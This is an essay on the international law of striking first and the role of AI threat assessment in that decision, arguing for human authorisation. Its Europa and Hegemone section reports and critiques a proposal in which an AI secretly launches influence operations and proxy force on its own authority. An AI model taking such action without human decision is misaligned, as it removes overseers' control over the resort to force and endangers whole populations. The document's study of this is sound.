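# AI threat assessment and the decision to strike first: why human authorisation matters

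## The law on striking first and where AI enters the decision

AI threat assessment is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate whether, when and how severely an adversary will attack. Intelligence agencies already use machine learning, software that finds statistical patterns in large bodies of data, to collect and analyse information, which gives AI an indirect influence on decisions about war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to play a more direct role soon, through systems that forecast an enemy's moves or recommend a response to the people who decide whether to go to war. A government that received a confident warning of attack might want to strike first. The rules on whether it could lawfully do so predate such systems and assume human judgement, and in most cases a person with legal authority would still have to give the order. There is dispute over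 how far a government can rely on such a warning and what the person's approval adds to it.

### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way at odds with the UN's purposes. Before the Charter, states commonly went to war for territory or political gain, according to *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), from Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. States can still press one another with sanctions, travel bans and other measures short of force, but they may use force only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's authorisation.

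Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state using it must report to the Council immediately. For example, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, Washington sent the Council a letter on 10 March that described the attacks as self-defence and as collective defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*).

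A border skirmish does not necessarily give a state the right to use force in self-defence. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, reserved the term "armed attack" for force that is serious in its scale and effects. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as enough to trigger the right. All of these rules concern the resort to force, a state's decision to begin using it. A separate body of law governs how the state then fights.

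### Four cases, sorted by time

The words "if an armed attack occurs" do not settle how early or how late a state may act. Roscini's (2026) study of AI and the law of self-defence, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, distinguishes the possibilities by the timing of the attack, and four of them are relevant here.

The easiest case is an attack already under way. Nobody seriously contests that the victim may use force to halt it. A state may respond to missiles in flight before they do any damage. It also doesn't have to strike back immediately, because it may need time to establish who attacked or to try something other than force.

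The next case is an attack that is over but may recur. If no further attack is reasonably foreseeable, a late response is a reprisal, which most lawyers regard as unlawful. If the attack was one episode in a wider campaign, they generally accept force to prevent the next episode. It can be hard to tell whether an attack has ended or only paused, and the 2026 war with Iran shows how much the legal case for force can depend on the answer. In a statement available from Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the US State Department's legal adviser said the legal case did not rely on an imminent attack and called the operation the latest round of a conflict that had never stopped. On this view, a state already in a conflict need not show again that an attack is imminent. The adviser took the principle from an earlier American position on armed groups and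 applied it to a state. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), on the Duke University law blog Lawfire, presents the same argument.

Most international lawyers were not convinced. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus that neither the United States nor Israel had suffered an actual or imminent armed attack, and cites the ceasefire of June 2025 as a reason to doubt that the earlier attack was ongoing. A later reply in Just Security called the legal adviser's reasoning unpersuasive and confused. Governments were more forgiving. Canada and Australia backed the operation, while Spain and Italy rejected its legality. The disagreement matters for threat assessment because, if the American reading is right, a state faces a lower legal standard when it acts on a forecast that an old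 enemy will resume fighting than on a forecast that a new one will start.

The legal question is harder when an armed attack is imminent but has not begun. Using force at that point is called anticipatory self-defence, and its classic statement followed a raid in 1837, when British militia from Upper Canada crossed to the American shore of the Niagara River and set adrift the *Caroline*, a steamboat that rebels were using. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied to Britain's defence of the raid that he would accept force only under a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence still start from the *Caroline* formula.

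Several scholars and some states accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack. Others do not, and the ICJ has never formally ruled on the point, as the Law Gazette notes. Many of the states that reject the right are in the Global South, according to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic in Middle East Eye. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, restated that position during the Iran war, the Mail & Guardian reported. Roscini leaves the dispute open but holds that, if the right exists, "imminent" must be read very strictly, to mean that the attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

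In the last case, an attack is merely possible, and most lawyers say a state may not strike first. Roscini finds no support for such preventive force in the wording of Article 51 or in the general practice of states. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, note the minority view of some scholars, who would let a state act against a specific and serious threat before it becomes imminent, or in the last feasible window for stopping it.

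An AI forecast would matter most in judging whether an attack is imminent or only possible, and outsiders can rarely check that judgement. After Israel struck Iran in June 2025, the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reported that experts disagreed about whether the strikes were legal, partly because the justification relied so heavily on intelligence that Israel had not disclosed.

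### Necessity and proportionality

Even a state that faces an armed attack must meet two conditions that come from customary international law rather than Article 51. Customary law consists of the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

Necessity means that the state has no reasonable alternative to force, such as negotiation, economic sanctions, police action or purely defensive cyber measures. The state need not have tried them all if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Once an attack is under way, lawyers presume almost conclusively that peaceful means will not work. Before an attack, the state has to show this, which is harder the further off the attack is. Roscini therefore treats imminence as evidence of necessity, although other lawyers treat it as a separate condition. Delay after an attack also counts against a state. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ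 found American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador's government had repelled the main rebel offensive.

Proportionality limits what the state may do once force is necessary. Some scholars compare the response with the attack. The ICJ reasoned somewhat like this in *Oil Platforms* (2003), where the United States had destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody. The Court held that this was not proportionate. Most scholars instead measure the response against its purpose, which is to stop the attack. They worry that a strict comparison could deprive a state of the only defence that would work. Scale still matters on their approach, because it can indicate that a response has become punishment. Duration, geography, the choice of targets and weapons, and the total harm matter too.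 The ICJ found that Uganda's seizure of Congolese airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from its border was neither necessary nor proportionate.

Under these conditions, a state that wants to act first must judge whether and how soon the attack is coming, whether diplomacy or the Security Council could avert it, and how large it would be. Without some reasonable expectation of the attack's size, the state cannot determine what response would be proportionate. Even a well-founded estimate of the probability of attack covers only part of what the state must judge.

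### From sensor to order

Most military AI of this kind consists of decision-support systems, which organise information, forecast events or recommend actions, and leave the decision to a person. Roscini, following the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, divides them into three types. Descriptive systems organise and present data, for example by picking out vehicles in hours of drone video. Predictive systems use past patterns to estimate the probability of future events. Prescriptive systems also recommend what to do. A single product can do all three. In Ukraine, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform maps Russian troop movements, flags threats and suggests courses of action, though in a war already under way. There is less evidence about AI's use in the decision to strike first, but Erskine and Miller cite reports that a national security consultancy and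 contractors working with US special forces have tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks.

Recommending a strike, unlike predicting an attack, requires a comparison of harms as well as a forecast. Deeks and colleagues describe what a state might ask software to calculate: the damage it could suffer if it waits, the damage it would cause by striking when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would do in reply. Somebody has to decide beforehand how much each of these counts. A recommendation to strike therefore includes a judgement about acceptable harm, which people may have made long before the crisis and without knowing its facts.

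Even a prescriptive system only informs the decision. In automated self-defence, the system makes the decision, starting a forcible response with no human choice on that occasion. Some fixed defences already work partly this way. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, uses a limited form of AI in choosing which incoming threats to intercept. Deeks and colleagues expect states to go further in cyber operations, where an attack may leave no time for a person to respond and software could launch a counter-attack on its own. Erskine and Miller hold that with decision support, humans still make the final decision on whether and when to use force, although software may displace some of their advisers.

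A leader seldom sees the raw data from satellites, intercepted communications and network sensors, so the people who interpret it matter. Software filters and labels the data, analysts weigh the output against other sources and write an assessment, and intelligence chiefs, commanders and lawyers turn the assessment into options. The president, prime minister or other person with the power under national law then decides whether to authorise force.

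AI can enter at any of these stages, and its outputs can build on one another. For example, an image classifier might label a convoy as missile launchers. A predictive model takes that label as an input and raises its estimate of attack. An analyst quotes the estimate, and an adviser, short of time, tells the leader that an attack is "very likely". The leader still makes the decision, but may not be able to see that the warning originated in one doubtful image.

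### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, State A has a system that monitors State B. The system estimates a 90 per cent chance that B will attack within 60 days and recommends a strike. B has no plan to attack, but A's leader reads the recommendation and authorises the strike.

The system is both predictive and prescriptive, and the leader made the decision. The 90 per cent figure measures how likely an attack is, whereas imminence in law concerns how close it is. An attack that is nearly certain to come at some point in the next two months may still leave A weeks to confront B with the evidence or go to the Security Council. On Roscini's strict reading, A has not shown that an attack was imminent, and its case for necessity is weak for the same reason. A state that accepted a looser reading might disagree. B had planned no attack, but that does not prove that the system was faulty.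 Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, will be wrong about one in ten of its 90 per cent predictions. Whether an honest mistake could excuse A is a separate and contested question. A's strike has started a war, and B, now under attack, may use force in reply unless the strike was lawful.

Three kinds of accountability could follow. State responsibility falls on A. A state that breaches international law must stop, offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach, and make full reparation, as Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote in an article quoted in The Tribune's *Araghchi asserts Iranian right to self-defense*. Individuals can also be held criminally responsible, above all for the crime of aggression, which covers political and military leaders who plan or start a manifestly unlawful use of force. Finally, leaders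 answer to their own institutions. Both houses of the US Congress, for example, voted on resolutions to curb the Iran war, which President Trump had begun without their authorisation. By D'Alessandra's account, the resolutions narrowly failed each time.

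## The case for AI assessment with human authorisation

In the invented case, State A's leader had one probability and one recommendation to go on. Supporters of AI in these decisions envisage software that helps with each judgement the law of self-defence requires, and a leader who weighs its outputs against everything else and remains free to reject them. Deeks and colleagues think algorithms could in some cases lead to "more accurate and defensible uses of force than we see today". Roscini thinks predictive algorithms can be an important part of a decision-maker's good-faith effort to answer the legal questions. Both also warn of error, and Roscini ends by urging caution.

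### How leaders decide now

The argument depends on how AI assessment compares with existing practice. In health care, policymakers routinely analyse how often a test will miss a disease or wrongly detect one, and how the two kinds of error add up. Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior political and military officials review the risks in similar detail before they use force, even though academics have written a great deal about how to do so. They do not claim to have shown this, and it would be hard to verify because states seldom disclose how they reach such decisions.

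In a formal analysis, A's advisers would have to state their assumptions, which others could then challenge. Suppose they put the harm from B's attack at 100 units, and the harm from striking first, including B's reply, at 60. Striking then has the lower expected harm only if the chance of attack is above 60 per cent, so a warning that puts the chance at 90 per cent favours a strike. If the advisers have underestimated B's reply and the true harm from striking is 95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent and the same warning favours waiting. A calculation that favours striking does not make a strike lawful, because A might still have a reasonable alternative to force.

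Written analysis would also leave a record. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a state that knows how its software weighed the evidence may be able to explain its decision better than one that relies on an official's "experience" or "intuition". Software also has no pride or anger to distort its estimates, although it can reproduce its builders' prejudices.

The leader contributes information the software lacks. For example, A's leader might have had a private assurance from B's foreign minister, or know that an important source has been unreliable before. Vold (2024), in *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, argues that AI could also strengthen the leader's own thinking by improving memory, planning and "mind-modelling", the ability to work out what other people think and want. She warns, however, that leaders could come to rely on it too much.

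### Five tasks for the software

The first task is to detect preparations for an attack. AI can process satellite images, intercepted messages, network traffic and news reports in quantities that analysts could not review in time. It can then issue an alert, for example that missile launchers have left their base, as evidence on whether an armed attack has begun or is close. Deeks and colleagues consider live cyber-attacks the most straightforward case, because software can match traffic to the profile of a known attack or flag it as unusual. They also cite a study in which Elena Labzina and Mark Nieman used machine learning to identify changes in authoritarian regimes' news coverage before armed conflict.

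An alert shows what an adversary is doing but not why. Iraq massed troops near Kuwait in 1990 and invaded. Later in the decade it moved troops towards the border again but did not invade. Deeks and colleagues treat this second movement as an example of posturing.

A government therefore also needs an estimate of how likely an attack is, when it would come and how large it would be. Roscini envisages models that draw on past conflicts, diplomatic communications, social media, military capabilities and geopolitical trends. The timing helps determine whether an attack is imminent, and the size helps determine whether the force would count as an armed attack and what response would be proportionate. State A's single figure for 60 days was not enough to judge either timing or size. A more useful system would give separate probabilities for different dates and sizes of attack. Roscini adds that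 it would have to show the grounds for its conclusion. The estimates may still be poor, because models have relatively few armed attacks by states since 1945 to learn from.

AI could help A apply the necessity test by comparing alternatives to force. Militaries already rehearse crises in war games, with people playing the adversary. Roscini expects AI to make the scenarios more realistic and to simulate the knock-on effects of each decision. A would enter what it knows about B's government, forces and economy, along with A's own options short of force, and the system would project the likely course of the crisis under each option. The results might support a strike by giving A grounds to expect that peaceful means would fail, or weigh against one by revealing an option that A's advisers had missed.

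A government that feels threatened may also overlook its adversary's fear. In Erskine's (2025) policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could improve what they call security dilemma sensibility. This is a leader's openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own state helped to cause that fear. They illustrate the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. These can show how AI might help, but not that it would have worked. Wheeler and Holmes also argue that AI cannot replace the trust that leaders build face to face.

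Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's report, would limit what states use AI-assisted warnings for. He prioritises tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack, which protect a state without committing it to a strike.

The fourth task is predicting the effects of a response, which helps a state judge whether that response is proportionate. The inputs include possible targets and weapons, maps of where people live, and data on infrastructure and the environment. The system uses these to estimate deaths, damage and the chance that the strike would stop the attack. Deeks and colleagues give the example of software that recommends hitting a command centre rather than a missile installation because this would stop the attack more effectively. A state would have to repeat the assessment as the fighting went on, since a response that is proportionate on the first day may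 not be a month later.

Militaries already estimate the incidental harm from individual strikes. Proportionality in self-defence is harder to model because it concerns the harm of the whole operation relative to its defensive aim. Deeks and colleagues think the two problems are similar enough that a solution "may only be a matter of time". That is plausible for physical effects such as blast damage, but less so for B's reaction. B's choice to back down, retaliate or widen the war is political, and probably no easier to predict than its choice to attack. Any simulation of how B would respond to sanctions has the same weakness.

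Lastly, software could estimate the chance that an attacker that has stopped will attack again in the short term, perhaps from its past conduct, current deployments and record of keeping ceasefires. Roscini compares this with the systems that some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, such as COMPAS in the United States. The chance of another attack bears on whether a late response would be lawful self-defence or a reprisal.

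The comparison with courts is not very reassuring. A court system deals with many defendants and can learn how many of those it released went on to offend. No state has comparable experience of other states' attacks. A forecast would also leave part of the legal question open. In the dispute over Iran, for example, even an accurate estimate that Iran would attack again would not have settled whether the earlier conflict was still going on.

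### A higher standard of information

Roscini concludes that access to these tools could also raise the legal standard of due diligence, the care that a state must take to inform itself before it acts. He reasons that a state must assess necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available when it responds, and that AI makes more information available.

If he is right, a government would find a strike harder to defend if it had a reliable system and didn't consult it, or if it consulted the system, learned that an attack was unlikely, and kept quiet about the result. On this argument, AI could restrain states as well as help them, because they could no longer claim that they could not have known. "Reasonably available" presumably depends on what a state has or could obtain, so a state with advanced systems would have to meet a higher legal standard than one without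 them.

The argument works only if the extra information is good. A system that produces many false alarms gives a state more information without making it better informed. The duty would also be to consider the output, not to obey it. In practice, a leader might find it hard to overrule a warning, because they would face criticism at home if an attack followed.

States would also have to take care with the software itself. Steiger (2024), in *Employment of AI in Decisions on the Use of Force*, concludes that states must develop and deploy such systems "only with the utmost care". For Deeks and colleagues, this includes testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards, and knowing its accuracy and limits. In her contribution to Erskine's report, Deeks advises states to be hesitant about systems that are no more accurate than people, partly because adversaries may forgive a human error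 more readily than a machine's. Buying a poor system would undermine a state's attempt to show that it had been diligent.

### Turning "reasonable" into code

The main technical objection is that a computer cannot apply the law of self-defence. A speed limit is a number, but necessity and proportionality depend on what is reasonable or excessive in the circumstances. Deeks and colleagues describe the problem as converting "contested and malleable concepts" into "discrete, binary decision trees", in which each yes-or-no answer leads to the next question. Programmers have already struggled to do this for domestic rules on who receives welfare benefits and who may board an aircraft. International law is likely to be harder, because its concepts are more general and states agree less about what they mean. A state's view can also change with its government. In addition, the people who write the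 code rarely have legal training.

Roscini regards this as perhaps the main challenge. He doubts that an algorithm could balance things as different as the need to repel an attack and the effects of the response. He notes that the problem would be smaller on the minority view, which compares the response with the attack, since software can compare quantities. But a state that adopted that view because it was easier to program would be changing the law to fit what software can do.

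The usual reply is that a system which only informs a decision does not need to encode these concepts. Deeks and colleagues call this use "far less radical" than letting an algorithm decide. Suppose A's software estimates a 70 per cent chance that B would stand down if A confronted it publicly with the evidence. The software does not need a definition of "reasonable" to produce that figure. A's leader and lawyers would decide whether a 70 per cent chance makes confrontation a reasonable alternative, given what would happen if it failed.

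This answers the objection if the system only makes predictions and the leader does not simply defer to it. The objection still applies to a system that recommends a strike, because a recommendation includes a judgement about acceptable harm. If the law's concepts cannot be put into code, the system must have based that judgement on something other than the law.

Even a prediction can depend on legal choices. To train a model to forecast armed attacks, somebody has to decide which past events count as attacks. Counting every border skirmish builds in something close to the American view of an armed attack, while counting only grave uses of force builds in the ICJ's. The resulting probabilities could differ widely, and the leader would see only the number. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that developers of military technology build legal interpretations and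 value judgements into its software and user interfaces in peacetime. He is mainly concerned with violations during war, but his point applies at least as well to a warning system. A state can reduce the problem by having lawyers work with the developers, as Deeks and colleagues recommend, and by telling the leader which definition the system uses.

Numerical estimates may also draw attention away from other considerations. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* argues that using AI for high-level choices favours quantifiable measures over unquantifiable ones. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) raises a similar worry that heavy reliance on computational models could displace judgement about context in proportionality decisions during a war. In A's case, the screen would show the estimated chance of attack but might not show the value of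 another week of diplomacy.

### What language models change

The objection about decision trees dates from 2018, before language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) could reason about a legal problem in ordinary prose. Such a model can discuss whether sanctions were a reasonable alternative without anyone having to define "reasonable" in code. Roscini's claim that AI systems cannot understand concepts or reason abstractly draws on a 2019 Red Cross report and is now out of date.

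Research on domestic law provides direct evidence on this. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but were usually more uniform. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours almost every time, as if the standard were a fixed rule.

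The models also tended to give the government more leeway than people did. Asked how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models gave 90. For the wait before a criminal trial, the medians were 6 weeks for people and 12 for the models. Patel and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on this pattern, because they told the models to give a number without any reasoning. There seems to be no equivalent test on the law of self-defence, but if the same tendency affected advice there, it would favour the government that wanted to strike.

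In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) found that across more than 10,000 simulated judgements, models were better at identifying which factors matter to ordinary people than at judging how much each one matters. Assessing proportionality largely means weighing such factors, so a model with this weakness could list every relevant consideration and still misjudge whether a response was excessive.

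Models can write persuasive arguments about international law. In *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) entered ten AI-written briefs in the Jessup competition, in which students argue a fictional international law case. The judges, who did not know that AI had written the briefs, gave them average to superior scores, with near-perfect marks for some. They also found invented citations and superficial analysis. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and a lawyer can check citations. But even a good brief makes the case for only one side, so a leader who asked a model to justify a strike would probably get a competent justification, whether or not the strike was lawful.

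Experiments on judging suggest that models can also be strict. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. The model disregarded how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had influenced the human judges at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner. He regards this rigidity as a possible weakness in a judge, but it might be more welcome in an adviser to an angry government, since a strict reading of necessity is meant to hold even when people are angry. However, the law of self-defence has far less settled precedent than most areas of domestic law.

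The technical objection has therefore lost most of its force, but a problem of authority remains. As *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it, any human or computer can put words on a page, and "it takes something more" to make them a legitimate act of legal interpretation. This is especially true where the law is disputed. States disagree about whether anticipatory self-defence exists at all, so a model has no agreed answer to match, and if it gives only one answer, it takes a side on its user's behalf.

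Language models also weaken the reply that the system only informs the leader. When software could only produce estimates, people had to make the legal judgement. A current model can produce the estimates, apply the law to them and draft the order, so a government now has to choose which of these tasks to give it. A's system could have reported the chance of attack for each week, the likely result of confronting B, and the best arguments for and against calling the attack imminent, without making a recommendation. A's leader would then have had to decide whether the law allowed a strike, instead of receiving a recommendation that already included that judgement.

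## The case for letting better prediction justify earlier force

Deeks and Roscini expect AI to give leaders better information for applying the existing law on the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*). Grimal and Pollard (2022) would change what that law allows. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, they argue that an AI able to calculate far enough ahead could lawfully authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. They call this pre-emptive self-defence, but other lawyers call it preventive force.

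By "embodied" AI they mean advanced AI in a robot, though little in their argument depends on the machine having a body. They accept that existing systems are not capable or reliable enough, and ask what the law should permit once prediction is much better.

### Testing necessity at a later date

Grimal and Pollard criticise the present rules because a state that waits until an attack has begun, or is unmistakably about to begin, may have little left to protect. In a nuclear war, a counter-strike launched once the enemy's missiles were in the air might be closer to reprisal than to defence. They would prefer the state to act while it can still prevent the harm.

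The requirement of necessity is an obstacle to using force earlier. In their example, a system predicts in 2021 that an attack will come in 2029. The state still has eight years to negotiate, impose sanctions or strengthen its defences. They would therefore apply the test to the later date, when those alternatives would have run out. They describe that date inconsistently, as the "moment of action", the "point of force" and the "point of attack", but the example works only if the system tests necessity in the circumstances it forecasts for 2029. They consider this legitimate because the system would have calculated every move and countermove in between, and so would already have established that only force could prevent the attack.

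Grimal and Pollard also want the system to count harms that would follow the war, such as damage to essential infrastructure that the target state could not afford to rebuild. The law of self-defence does not require this. They offer it as a safeguard, so that a state which is allowed to act earlier also has to consider more of the consequences.

The last part of the argument is that the system may act sooner if that would cause less harm than waiting. For instance, a propaganda campaign that led a population to remove an aggressive leader might kill fewer people than a bombing campaign launched after that leader had started a war.

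Their test turns these ideas into a procedure. The system must first identify a threat that breaches the UN Charter, and establish that the adversary will be able and willing to carry it out and that the attack would be grave. It then applies the necessity test at the later date. Finally, it must check that any force would be directed only at military objectives and that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive, and it must take the aftermath into account.

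### Europa and Hegemone

Grimal and Pollard apply the test to an invented crisis. Europa is an island state, and Hegemone is a rival about 5,000 miles away. Both have nuclear weapons. Hegemone has spent 15 years building up its forces, and its leaders have said the world would be better off without Europa. Europa has suffered a growing number of cyber-attacks and has solid intelligence that they came from Hegemone. It does not consider any of them an armed attack. Hegemone has also massed troops in several places, including Ganymede, an island 30 miles from Europa. Hegemone says the troops are on an exercise.

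Existing law does not allow Europa to strike. It has not suffered an armed attack, so a literal reading of Article 51 gives it no right to use force. Anticipatory self-defence probably would not justify a strike either, because Europa does not know what form an attack would take or where it would happen, and it still has time to deliberate and a choice of means.

Europa could instead try to influence people abroad, with or without AI. It could persuade Hegemone's citizens to seek a different future, stir up hostility to the troops on Ganymede, or encourage Thebe, Hegemone's neighbour, to retake a disputed territory while Hegemone's army was elsewhere. Grimal and Pollard call this constant effort "perpetual self-defence". They think it would probably be lawful, since it is not itself a use of force and any violence that followed would be too remote from it. This argument is easier to accept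 for a publicity campaign than for encouraging an invasion. They also admit that the threat to Europa may be too close for the slower options to work.

In the next version, Europa has an AI that monitors Hegemone, predicts its behaviour and has the authority to run influence operations itself. The AI calculates that an attack on Europa's vital centre has become inevitable unless Europa acts. It secretly starts an operation to get other people to use force against Hegemone, which Grimal and Pollard call "self-defence by proxy". They believe the law should allow this and perhaps already does. They accept that acting even ten days before an attack may be too early under the law as lawyers now understand it, but they expect a warning ten years ahead will not always seem unreasonable.

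The article considers only at the end whether the AI could order a direct strike if no other reasonable course remained. It cites a false alarm in the 1980s, when a Soviet satellite system called Oko wrongly reported the launch of five American missiles and the officer on duty trusted his instinct over the machine. It argues that old technology should not settle a debate about future technology, but leaves the question of a direct strike open. It does argue firmly that an AI should sometimes be able to act first "at the very least in the form of influence communications". The abstract and concluding section make broader claims, but the analysis does not establish a case for AI-ordered missile strikes.

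Grimal and Pollard also stipulate the point most in doubt, that the AI has verified the threat. Nothing about the troops on Ganymede shows whether they are preparing an invasion or taking part in an exercise. The scenario can show what might follow from reliable foresight, but it gives no reason to think that such foresight is possible.

### A probability, a chess game and eight years' warning

Roscini replies that the argument depends on mistaking statistical probability for certainty. Grimal and Pollard suggest that an AI might one day predict "all possible futures", even if it could not predict the actual one. But a state cannot tell from a list of possible futures which one will happen, and the uncertainty grows with time. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that Hegemone's leaders will keep to a plan to attack, the chance that they will still be keeping to it after eight years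 is only 43 per cent.

This reply undermines the claim that an attack is inevitable, but it does not rule out every use of forecasts, because a state can seldom be certain even of an attack that seems hours away. The proposal relies on inevitability to limit when a state may use force. Without that limit, the comparison of harms could justify force against a neighbour that would almost certainly never have attacked. Suppose a war in 2029 would cause 1,000 units of harm, and acting now would cause 50 and certainly prevent it. Acting now then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of war is above 5 per cent.

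Grimal and Pollard liken their system to a chess engine that works out the opening, the middle game and the endgame. Roscini points out that chess has few participants and restricted moves, while a real crisis has an infinite number of variables. Even chess engines do not calculate every possible game, but search the promising lines and estimate the rest. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that the real world is far less limited than a chessboard, and they rely on future systems to handle the added complexity. They also concede that if Hegemone had a similar AI, each system might try to bluff the other, and the exchanges could make both useless. This is a serious weakness because rival powers tend to acquire similar technology.

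Roscini's remaining objection is that a longer warning gives the threatened state more time to find a peaceful solution and puts it under more pressure to do so. That would be true even of a perfect forecast. If necessity is tested in the circumstances of 2029, the state still has the intervening eight years in which to look for a peaceful solution.

Grimal and Pollard could answer that their system has already examined every peaceful option and found that all of them fail. But a state need not try alternatives that are bound to fail. If the system could show in 2021 that diplomacy was hopeless, the state could meet that part of the necessity test then, and there would be no reason to move the test. If the system could not show this, moving the test would only hide alternatives the state still had. Either way, the state would still need to explain why it had a right of self-defence years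 before any attack.

The forecast would also be very hard to check afterwards. If Europa acted and no attack came, its government could say the operation had worked, and its critics could say Hegemone had never intended to attack.

### The last window of opportunity

Some lawyers defend earlier force on grounds that do not depend on better prediction. In 2003 Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued that a state should not have to "take the first hit" if it could defend itself by acting first. On his view, a state may act in the "last possible window of opportunity" to defend itself effectively, and imminence does not depend on how soon the attack will come. He also required that the attack be almost certain, that the adversary be capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to it, and that alternatives short of force have failed or be unlikely to succeed.

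Schmitt's test is narrower than Grimal and Pollard's proposal. It requires a state to show that it will lose its chance to stop the attack if it waits, whereas Grimal and Pollard would let a state act while later chances remained, if acting sooner did less harm. Both approaches make prediction much more important than it is under the traditional rule, which requires an attack to be close in time. A reliable warning of an attack next year does not justify a strike today under that rule, but it might under Schmitt's test if the state could also show that it would be unable to stop the attack later.

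A looser approach to imminence would give software an even more direct role. JUSTICE (2025), a legal journal, quotes factors that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed in 2012 for attacks by armed groups. They include the probability of an attack, its likely scale and the chance of a better opportunity to act later. A predictive system could produce a figure for each, but someone would still have to weigh them, and Bethlehem set no probability above which an attack counts as imminent.

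Better prediction could also weaken the case for striking early. A state that trusts its system to detect the final preparations for an attack can wait for them before acting. The last-window argument is most persuasive when a government expects to lose track of the threat or become unable to reach it.

In *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025), Kevin Jon Heller first objects that states have not accepted the test. Britain, the United States and Australia have claimed the right to use force under it, and Heller adds Israel because of what it told the Security Council in June 2025. He contrasts these four with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. In 2019 the movement's ministers called Article 51 "restrictive", said that states should not reinterpret it and condemned the doctrine of pre-emptive attack. Heller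 overstates a little when he says that 120 states have explicitly called the last-window test unlawful, since the passages he quotes do not name it. But those passages are hard to reconcile with the test, and four states are far too few to change customary law over the objections of so many others.

He also thinks states should not adopt the test in future. He agrees that requiring states to wait for an attack to begin may be too strict in an age of hypersonic weapons. But he expects that, without a requirement that the attack be close in time, states would make more honest mistakes about an adversary's intentions and more false claims of self-defence. He considers the false claims more likely.

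Heller argues that the test stretches too easily, and compares two of Schmitt's articles as evidence. In 2022 Schmitt said that Russia could not justify invading Ukraine, and he listed the capability to mount an armed attack as an essential element of the test. In 2025 Iran did not have a nuclear weapon, but Schmitt suggested that it could be enough that Iran was likely to acquire one soon. Heller asks how soon and how likely, and whether "likelihood" means more probable than not or something closer to proof.

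AI could help with the second of those questions by estimating the chance that a state will build a weapon within a year. It could not decide whether a 60 per cent chance justifies a war. That is a choice about what the law should be, and states have not made it.

Heller names Nicholas Tsagourias as one of the lawyers who invoked the test to justify Israel's attack, but Tsagourias had raised doubts about evidence from machines two years earlier. In *Digitalization and its Systemic Impact on the Use of Force Regime* (2023), he asked whether machine-analysed data on troop movements would be enough to show that force was imminent, or whether a state would also need political, historical and psychological evidence. He noted that these systems mostly find correlations, which do not establish causes, and that assessments of future threats can produce many false alarms and missed attacks.

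### Iran in June 2025

The strikes on Iran tested these arguments in practice, but none of the justifications and legal analyses considered here shows that an AI assessment influenced the decision to strike in June 2025 or the decision in February 2026. Intelligence agencies may have used AI to process some of the underlying information. The use of AI to choose targets in the 2026 war came after leaders had already decided to fight.

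On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, missile forces and senior commanders. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, describing the strikes as collective self-defence of Israel. The Israeli military had said that Israel faced an imminent existential threat because Iran was closer than ever to obtaining nuclear weapons and its leaders had spoken of destroying Israel. Just Security also noted media reports that Israeli intelligence had found Iran using its talks with the United States as cover for final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon.

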